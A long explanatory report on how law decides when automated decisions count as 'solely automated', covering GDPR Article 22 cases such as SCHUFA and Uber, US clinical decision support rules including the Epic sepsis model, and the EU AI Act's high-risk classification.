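SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information about how likely people are to pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

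OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

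SCHUFA's argument that the bank makes the decision fits the wording of Article 22 well, because a scoring company does not grant or refuse loans. But the Wiesbaden court saw that this reading would leave a borrower unable to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

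The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score. To establish that the score significantly affected the consumer, the court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score is too low. Where a score plays such a "determining role", the company that produces it has made a decision under Article 22. The court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, companies might circumvent the article by splitting the work between them.

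SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### From autonomy towards influence

The court kept the word "solely" but applied it to an earlier step. In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, it moved the decision from the stage where somebody selects an outcome to the stage where software analyses the data. Nearly every score is fully automated at that stage, so the autonomy condition excludes very little. Whether Article 22 covers a score depends on how heavily the recipient relies on it, which makes the rule partly an influence trigger.

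The court did not have to measure that reliance. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the CJEU based its answer on the German court's description of what lenders do. In another case the parties might dispute that description, and a high refusal rate would not show how much a lender relies on the score. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at Bank A read the whole file and would have refused 90 of them without the score, so the score accounts for about five refusals. Staff at Bank B would have refused only 50 without it, so it accounts for about 45. Both banks refuse "in almost all cases", but the score accounts for about nine times as many refusals at Bank B.

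The law is also hard to apply to scores that influence a decision without determining it. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Lölfing and Boardman point out that a lender may combine a score with income, employment and an interview, and that it is unclear when the score stops being decisive. They also note that Hamburg's data protection authority reads the judgment broadly. A broad reading could cover software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims.

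It is also uncertain whether the judgment applies within a single organisation. The court emphasised that the case involved three parties, and part of its reasoning was that the bank lacked the information OQ wanted. A welfare agency that runs its own fraud software has that kind of information. However, a court could still extend the reasoning to an agency whose officers approve whatever its software recommends, because the concern about circumvention applies equally there.

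The ruling creates a practical problem for scoring companies because their legal position depends on what their customers do. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that follows it but only as an input at one that weighs it against other evidence. A scoring company can't tell which applies by inspecting its own software, so it would need to find out how its customers use the score or assume that they all rely on it.

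In February 2025 the CJEU clarified what people gain once Article 22 applies. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that considers part of this information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. After this ruling, SCHUFA's answer to OQ would be much harder to defend.

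### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

SCHUFA concerned a human at a different company, whereas the Amsterdam cases concerned humans inside the company that ran the software. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. The drivers said a computer had made the decision, and they wanted to know how Uber had reached it.

Uber argued that software only produced the first signal. It said a specialised risk team then investigated, following internal protocols and its own experience, and that two employees on the team had to agree before an account was closed. The district court accepted this description in March 2021. According to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the court found that the deactivation did not happen without human intervention because the two employees made the final decision. The law firm De Clercq adds that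 the court described their work as "meaningful human intervention".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it held that human oversight must be more than a token act, and that Uber had not shown that the review by its team in Kraków was more than "purely symbolic". Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before closing their accounts, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* records that it treated the closures as final. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, reports that the court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

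The two courts reached opposite results on the same arrangement because they expected different evidence. The first-instance court accepted the requirement that two people agree as sufficient, while the appeal court required Uber to show that their agreement was more than a formality. The appeal court's approach makes it much harder to escape the rule by adding an approval step, and it puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. But the court did not establish how often the reviewers rejected a fraud signal, or how often they were right to do so. A company with careful reviewers but poor documentation could lose a similar case.

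The ruling was one of three that the court gave that day on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In Ola's case, WageIndicator reports, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. Across the three rulings, the court treated processes including fraud scores, ride allocation and pricing as automated decisions. The rulings came eight months before SCHUFA. The fraud score is a close parallel to that case because it too is an assessment that somebody may act on later. Metikoš (2023) concludes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, with major consequences for the disputed "right to an explanation" in the GDPR.

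In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give drivers the explanations, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and not telling drivers enough about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

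The fine covers a simpler situation than the Amsterdam judgments. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions were usually brief, as quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also considers the amount disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes the fraud suspensions and the other years.

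The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so it does not measure the harm to drivers. Still, the fine shows that the ban in Article 22 can have serious consequences for a company with no human reviewer. Permanent deactivations for fraud, which two people approved, are not among the decisions CNIL lists. A company reading the case might conclude that adding a human reviewer is the safest course.

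### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under joint guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Teaching slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden law professor's site, summarise the guidelines as saying that human intervention may not be merely symbolic.

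Most of these criteria describe the reviewer's position, which an inspector can check from job descriptions and access rights. The reviewer's actual influence on decisions is harder to check. The Polish employment clerks had the authority to change every profile and rarely did so, but that doesn't show how many profiles needed changing. The guidelines set no minimum rate of changes, and a fixed rate would be a bad idea because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct recommendations.

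The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. An officer's decision to stop benefit payments mainly because of a fraud score is therefore more likely to count as solely automated than a decision for which the officer used software only to find a file. The Act does not define how much a decision can depend on profiling before it counts as solely automated.

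The UK Parliament widened the trigger and weakened the rules it activates. Since 5 February 2026, British organisations may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

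The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* argued that the change in most cases takes away people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, and misses a chance to improve the remaining safeguards. Another weakness is that the minister may define by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This could give organisations certainty, but it could also allow a government to declare a type of review meaningful without evidence that reviewers catch errors.

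The same Act contains a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could intervene but never does would be enough to keep a decision outside that definition, but would probably not count as meaningful involvement under the general rule.

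The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. In *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI, a technology office for London's local authorities, advises public bodies in the city that review should be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". LOTI also distinguishes review before a decision, which affects whether the decision is solely automated, from review as a safeguard, which is a duty that may apply either way.

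In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that better wording will be enough. They argue that European technology law keeps inserting humans as a safeguard without specifying what they are supposed to achieve. Article 22 offers human intervention as a remedy when automation fails, and the AI Act adds its own oversight duties, but reviewers can easily end up rubber-stamping decisions. They also question the assumption that human judgement is the safer default, since it may protect bad practices simply because people carry them out. They want researchers to test the timing, quality and expertise of human input, and suggest that legislators could agree on shared definitions of oversight, intervention and review. Shared definitions would help an organisation that has to comply with several laws at once, but regulators could not use them to determine whether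 a particular team catches errors.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the Union's digital rules. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that could easily employ loan officers has trouble arguing that automation is necessary.

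EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, likewise saw it as a move away from the general ban. Industry supporters welcomed it as a clarification. The dispute is about what an organisation may do once a decision is solely automated. The Commission's text kept the word "solely", so it would not have extended the article to more of the decisions that people make with automated assistance.

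Member states were less enthusiastic. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament that month as still far apart. The existing Article 22 remained in force in early December.

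### In defence of "solely"

The "solely automated" condition has a sensible purpose. Almost every office decision now involves software, from a teacher's mark sheet to a bank's affordability calculator. If Article 22 covered every significant decision made with software, an organisation would need consent, a contract or a specific law before an employee could use a computer to help make one. A ban is a strong consequence, so there is good reason to reserve it for cases in which nobody has considered the person at all. In the British reform, Parliament could adopt a wider trigger partly because it attached lighter duties to it.

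Data protection law still applies when a system only assists a decision. The CJEU stressed in SCHUFA that all processing of personal data must follow the GDPR's general principles, including fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. The organisation must also have a lawful basis and be able to show that it complies. LOTI notes that many British decisions outside the rules on automated decisions are still subject to duties of human review and transparency, under data protection law or other rules for public bodies.

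How much this helps depends on who made the decision. A benefit claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, whatever part software played. A rejected borrower has no general right to a loan and often nobody to appeal to, so the rights in Article 22 matter more to them. OQ's case shows what the general duties can leave out. She learned her score and roughly how SCHUFA calculated it, but not which facts had counted against her. Whether she could demand more depended on whether the score was a "decision".

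Legislators can also grant some of those rights without the ban. Under the European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit, lenders can still use scores to assist their staff, but borrowers have a right to an explanation and human review whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of their data, even if an employee makes the final decision.

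## Clinical decision support in United States device law

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out most advisory software by implication, whereas United States medical device law exempts some of it explicitly. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, removed certain software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it before sale. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law article, describes Congress as "expressly stripping FDA of jurisdiction" over some medical software, though it adds that some of this software was arguably never a device.

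### Four conditions

As FDA sets out the conditions, a software function is exempt only if its maker intends all of the following:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from an instrument such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
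3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The first two conditions concern data rather than autonomy, so software that looks for tumours in X-rays remains a device even if a radiologist makes every diagnosis. The other two concern the person who receives the advice. Software that advises patients is not exempt, because the exemption depends on a professional judging the advice.

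FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended users, describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, and showing the clinician the relevant patient data, including what is missing. In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests several follow-up options after a mammogram, and the clinician has time to consider them. The program is still a device, partly because the clinician can't tell which patient data it used or which mattered most.

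This test is stricter than asking whether a human signs off, but it establishes only that a clinician could review a recommendation. In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes that the clinician is "expected to have sufficient time and training". The software's legal status stays the same if a hospital gives its doctors two minutes per patient. FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but the condition doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch in practice. The dermatology physicians described earlier could read the passages their model cited, and some still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

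### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

FDA explains in non-binding guidance how it interprets the four conditions and which products it intends to oversee. In the September 2022 version, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA relied on automation bias. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than one item on a list, and that urgent decisions leave them too little time to consider other information. Software that gave a specific diagnosis, a risk score or an urgent alarm therefore failed the third condition and remained a device.

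This made the exemption depend partly on how much the software was expected to influence clinicians, because FDA continued to regulate the kinds of advice it expected them to follow. FDA cited only one conference paper as evidence, a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions.

FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say the changes to the third condition are perhaps the most significant. A program that gives a single recommendation still fails that condition, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. FDA also deleted its statement that a risk score for a specific disease always fails the third condition.

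| Software for clinicians | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments, with its basis explained | Exempt | Exempt |
| Single recommendation where only one option is appropriate | Device | Device, but FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Score for future cardiovascular risk, from ordinary records | Device | Device, but FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Score for cardiovascular risk in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
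| Sepsis or stroke alarm | Device | Device |
| Analysis of a medical image | Device | Device |

One sensible reason to be more lenient about single recommendations is that, under the 2022 guidance, a program that found only one suitable antibiotic might have had to list unsuitable ones to stay exempt. A ranked list may also offer little protection, since a busy clinician can take the first item. But FDA doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. A program that wrongly rules out the alternatives may therefore seem to qualify, even though its advice is the kind that most needs checking.

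FDA also changed some of its examples. In 2022 it classified software as a device if it picked a specific chemotherapy drug based on a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. The 2026 list of exempt software includes similar software that tells a clinician that a patient belongs to the group for which a particular drug is approved. Software that identifies possible opioid addiction is no longer on FDA's list of devices, but FDA did not give it a new classification.

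FDA now mostly assesses urgency under the fourth condition instead of the third. A tool for urgent decisions fails that condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its advice. This part of the test comes closest to depending on whether review will happen, but its limits are vague. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA treats a prediction about the next 24 hours differently from one about "future" events without saying where the line falls.

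Neither version excludes complex or proprietary models. In 2022 FDA wanted developers to summarise the software's logic or methods. Now it wants a summary of the "general approach", in whatever detail suits the user, and mentions logic and methods only as an example. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies that want to protect their technology. A model that does not indicate which facts influenced its advice would probably still fail, as the mammogram program does.

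FDA reissued its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January with a minor correction to its wording on urgent decisions. That version was still the final one on the agency's page in early September.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it as often as every 15 minutes, and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model never acted alone, because clinicians still decided whether to treat the patient.

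The regulatory status of Epic's sepsis model is hard to establish. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools operated without FDA review because hospitals deployed them as general decision support. Epic's was probably one of them. According to the same report, Bayesian Health became the first company to get FDA clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis, in 2026. FDA has explicitly listed sepsis alarms as devices since its 2022 guidance, four years after hospitals began using Epic's model.

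In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model based on existing records. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

Researchers first measured the Epic Sepsis Model's discrimination, or how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

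According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it generated alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, or about 2,700, so the model caught roughly 900 cases and missed 1,800 while raising alerts in almost 7,000 stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

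Epic's better figures were not necessarily wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

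These figures measure the model's predictions but not clinicians' responses, and doctors may have recognised many of the missed cases themselves. Still, the missed cases expose a weakness in the Act's fourth condition. A clinician can review the basis of an alert, but when the model fails to raise one, there is no recommendation to review. FDA's definition of automation bias includes cases where people fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

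The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model may have been picking up doctors' suspicions, since a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, which then raise the score. If so, a doctor who takes the alert as independent confirmation would be relying on their own earlier guess.

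Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. It had a higher AUC than the first version at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold that works at one may not work at another.

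Wong and colleagues report, citing Epic's figures, that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah gives an AI much more autonomy than Epic's model has, but for a much narrower task. In October 2026 an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physician review loosens in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

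Utah's contract with Nolla (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts twelve months and waives certain state rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla must report to the state and supply data for statistical validation. It can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

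An autonomy trigger would impose stricter rules once physicians stop approving each prescription. Utah instead limits the harm a mistake can do and checks the results as the AI gains independence. The wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a missed case of sepsis. But even with the short list, the AI could still mistake a more serious skin disease for acne.

The early stages also provide only limited evidence of safety. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians notice every serious error, but those approving prescriptions in the first stage may miss some because of automation bias.

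Utah's permission doesn't settle the system's status under federal law. Even a version that only advised patients which cream to use would not be exempt under the Cures Act.

### Faster access and professional duty

Supporters of the exemption argue that FDA review delays useful tools. The agency received Bayesian Health's application in March 2025 and cleared it at the end of April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Nearly 14 months is a long wait for software that might save lives. Such a wait would be even harder to justify for much of what the Act exempts, such as reminders about cancer screening or warnings that two drugs interact.

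Critics of the 2022 guidance thought FDA had reclaimed some of the authority Congress had removed. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy objected in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Act. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says critics also blamed it for inhibiting innovation. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the revised guidance allows more products to reach the market without review.

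Review can also improve a product, however. Bayesian's chief executive, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News that the company had spent years working with FDA to define sepsis reliably, test the model in varied hospitals, assess the risks of missed cases and excessive alerts, and plan monitoring after sale. Saria has a commercial interest in presenting clearance as valuable, but the first Epic model did badly in these areas. Bayesian's product is advisory too. Under FDA's classification, reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, clinicians must not use such a device as the sole factor in assessing a patient. Regulators can therefore require evidence about a system that does not act alone.

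Supporters also point out that doctors and nurses already have a duty to use their own judgement, whatever the software recommends. That duty works best against mistakes a professional can see in a single case, such as a recommendation for a drug the patient is allergic to, and less well against a model that performs poorly overall. A doctor who sees a few sepsis patients a month can't tell that an alarm misses two-thirds of cases; the Michigan researchers needed thousands of records to find out. Hospitals could do the same with their own data, as Wong and colleagues recommend, but they commonly introduce such tools without testing them first. Gonzalez and Newberger raise a similar concern about the 2026 revision, which lets some risk scores reach clinicians without an outside check that developers have validated them.

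The Act lets the health secretary bring exempt software back under device law by finding, after a public comment period, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This backup trigger is based on the software's effects. The secretary must also publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software, as FDA explains. Both safeguards depend on somebody gathering evidence of harm, but the exemption removes the review in which developers would have had to supply it.

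## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and binds both *providers*, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and *deployers*, the organisations that use them. Its definition of an AI system mentions autonomy, but almost any software that produces an output by itself is autonomous enough to qualify. The heavier duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and adding a human reviewer generally doesn't change its classification. United States device law, by contrast, exempts some medical software partly because a clinician can review its advice.

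### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to Recital 12 in the preamble, such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

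The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, interpret this condition so broadly that it excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system qualifies even if a person must enter every input, as long as nobody controls the output or specifies it exactly. The Commission gives the example of an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to facts a person enters and produces a recommendation. Software that labels a benefits claim "likely fraud" is therefore autonomous enough to qualify, even if an officer makes every decision.

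One criticism of the autonomy condition is that it excludes almost nothing. Even a pocket calculator seems to meet it, since the user types in the figures and the device works out the answer. The calculator falls outside the Act only because it doesn't infer anything. The European Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", so the autonomy condition excludes little that the inference condition doesn't already exclude.

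The condition is also unclear. The recital requires "some degree" of independence, while the guidelines at one point require "some reasonable degree" without explaining what is reasonable. The guidelines also describe predictions as the output that needs the least human involvement, but then describe decisions as fully automated, with no human intervention. These flaws matter less because a system's duties mostly do not depend on its exact level of autonomy, and the wording usefully keeps decision-support systems within the Act.

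### A risk score made of points

The inference condition excludes more systems. Recital 12 leaves out software that automatically follows "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the guidelines describe four groups of simple systems that may fall outside the definition:

- tools that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, such as a weather simulation with a learned shortcut for modelling clouds
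- basic data processing, such as a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of sales by region
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

None of these exclusions depends on how much the output influences a decision. Suppose a welfare agency scores claims with a fixed formula that gives three points for a recent change of address, two for self-employment and four for a missing payslip. The software flags any claim with six points or more, and officers stop payment on nearly every flagged claim. Whether the software is an AI system under the Act depends on how the point values were chosen.

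| How the agency set the points | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Senior officers chose them by judgement | Probably not, because people defined all the rules |
| An analyst fitted them to past cases with logistic regression, a standard statistical method | Unclear |
| A machine-learning model derived them from hundreds of details about past claimants | Yes |

The middle case is unclear because the guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", and treat long use of a system as a sign that it does only basic data processing. A provider could read the exclusion as covering any score based on regression. On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers only tools that make such calculations faster, and a score whose points were learned from data would still count as AI.

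The boundary around hand-written rules is also unclear. In its guidelines, the European Commission cites early medical expert systems, which applied rules supplied by doctors, as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The agency's points could count as encoded expertise if the officers who chose them were experienced fraud investigators.

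There is a case for leaving the hand-made score out of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. An official can recalculate a points score by hand, and the same facts always give the same score. It may be a benefit if the Act encourages agencies to choose a simple formula over an opaque model that is no more accurate.

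But a simple formula can still be inaccurate or biased, for example if people from one ethnic group move house more often. Its simplicity also doesn't help claimants if the agency keeps the formula secret. GDPR Article 22 avoids this gap because it covers automated processing whether or not the software counts as AI.

### Uses that count as high-risk

The Act imposes no duties for most software that meets the definition. The heavier duties apply to *high-risk* systems, whose providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of adequate quality and keep technical documentation, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it.

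An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The list of such uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

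Much of the list describes advisory work. It includes systems intended to evaluate job candidates, establish a person's credit score, assess eligibility for public benefits, or "assist a judicial authority" in researching the law and applying it to facts. One entry covers systems intended "to make decisions" about promotion or dismissal. Read alone, that wording might exclude software that only advises a manager, but the same entry also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

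The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because a person's presence does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire. Adding an approval button therefore does not exempt a system from the rule, though it can under an autonomy trigger.

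The test depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Carmakers can similarly set a car's automation level by stating what the driver must do. In draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to limit this freedom. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. An employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants may legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

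A fixed list is fairly easy to apply before anyone uses the system, but it can omit harmful uses. A tool that ranks prospective tenants for a private landlord appears to fall outside Annex III unless it evaluates their creditworthiness. Even for credit, the draft guidelines exclude assessing a company owner whose finances back a loan to the company, although the owner could lose the business because of a wrong assessment. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, subject to conditions in the Act, and must review the list every year.

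### The exception for systems without material influence

Article 6(3), as published on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a system that Annex III would otherwise cover if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53 explains that such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, "whether human or automated". In this part of the Act, classification depends on the system's influence on the decision, regardless of whether a human or a machine makes it.

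In practice, a provider does not have to measure influence. It has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission interprets narrowly in its draft:

1. **The system performs a narrow procedural task.** It may sort school applications by the year group applied for, find duplicate documents or flag incomplete forms. It may not score or rank material, or label it "useful" or "less useful".
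2. **It improves the result of completed human work.** It may polish the wording of a finished text or point out contradictions in it. It may not propose a substantially different answer or change anyone's rights or economic position.
3. **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** It may show that a teacher has marked one class unusually harshly. It may not replace or influence the completed assessment without "proper human review", which in the Commission's view means reconsidering all the evidence as well as the system's output.
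4. **It performs a preparatory task.** It may index files or find the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. It may not recommend what to do about the claim.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the nature and degree of human involvement can support an argument that a system does only limited or preparatory work. The provider still has to show what the system's task is, and cannot get the exemption merely by requiring a person to take part.

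The four conditions are easier to check than a system's influence on a decision, but they do not always reflect it. A search tool counts as preparatory, yet it may determine the outcome by missing the one letter that proves a claim. By contrast, the draft guidelines treat any specific recommendation on a case as playing a "decisive role", even if officials usually ignore it. The pretrial score in Dane County, Wisconsin, barely changed the judge's overall release rate, but a similar AI system in Europe could not qualify as preparatory. This mismatch may be acceptable because providers can apply the test before a system is in use, when nobody knows how often people will follow its output.

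A system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which in the GDPR's sense means evaluating them automatically. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve predicting or judging anything about them. Assessing a shipment's risk from its route and contents is not necessarily profiling either.

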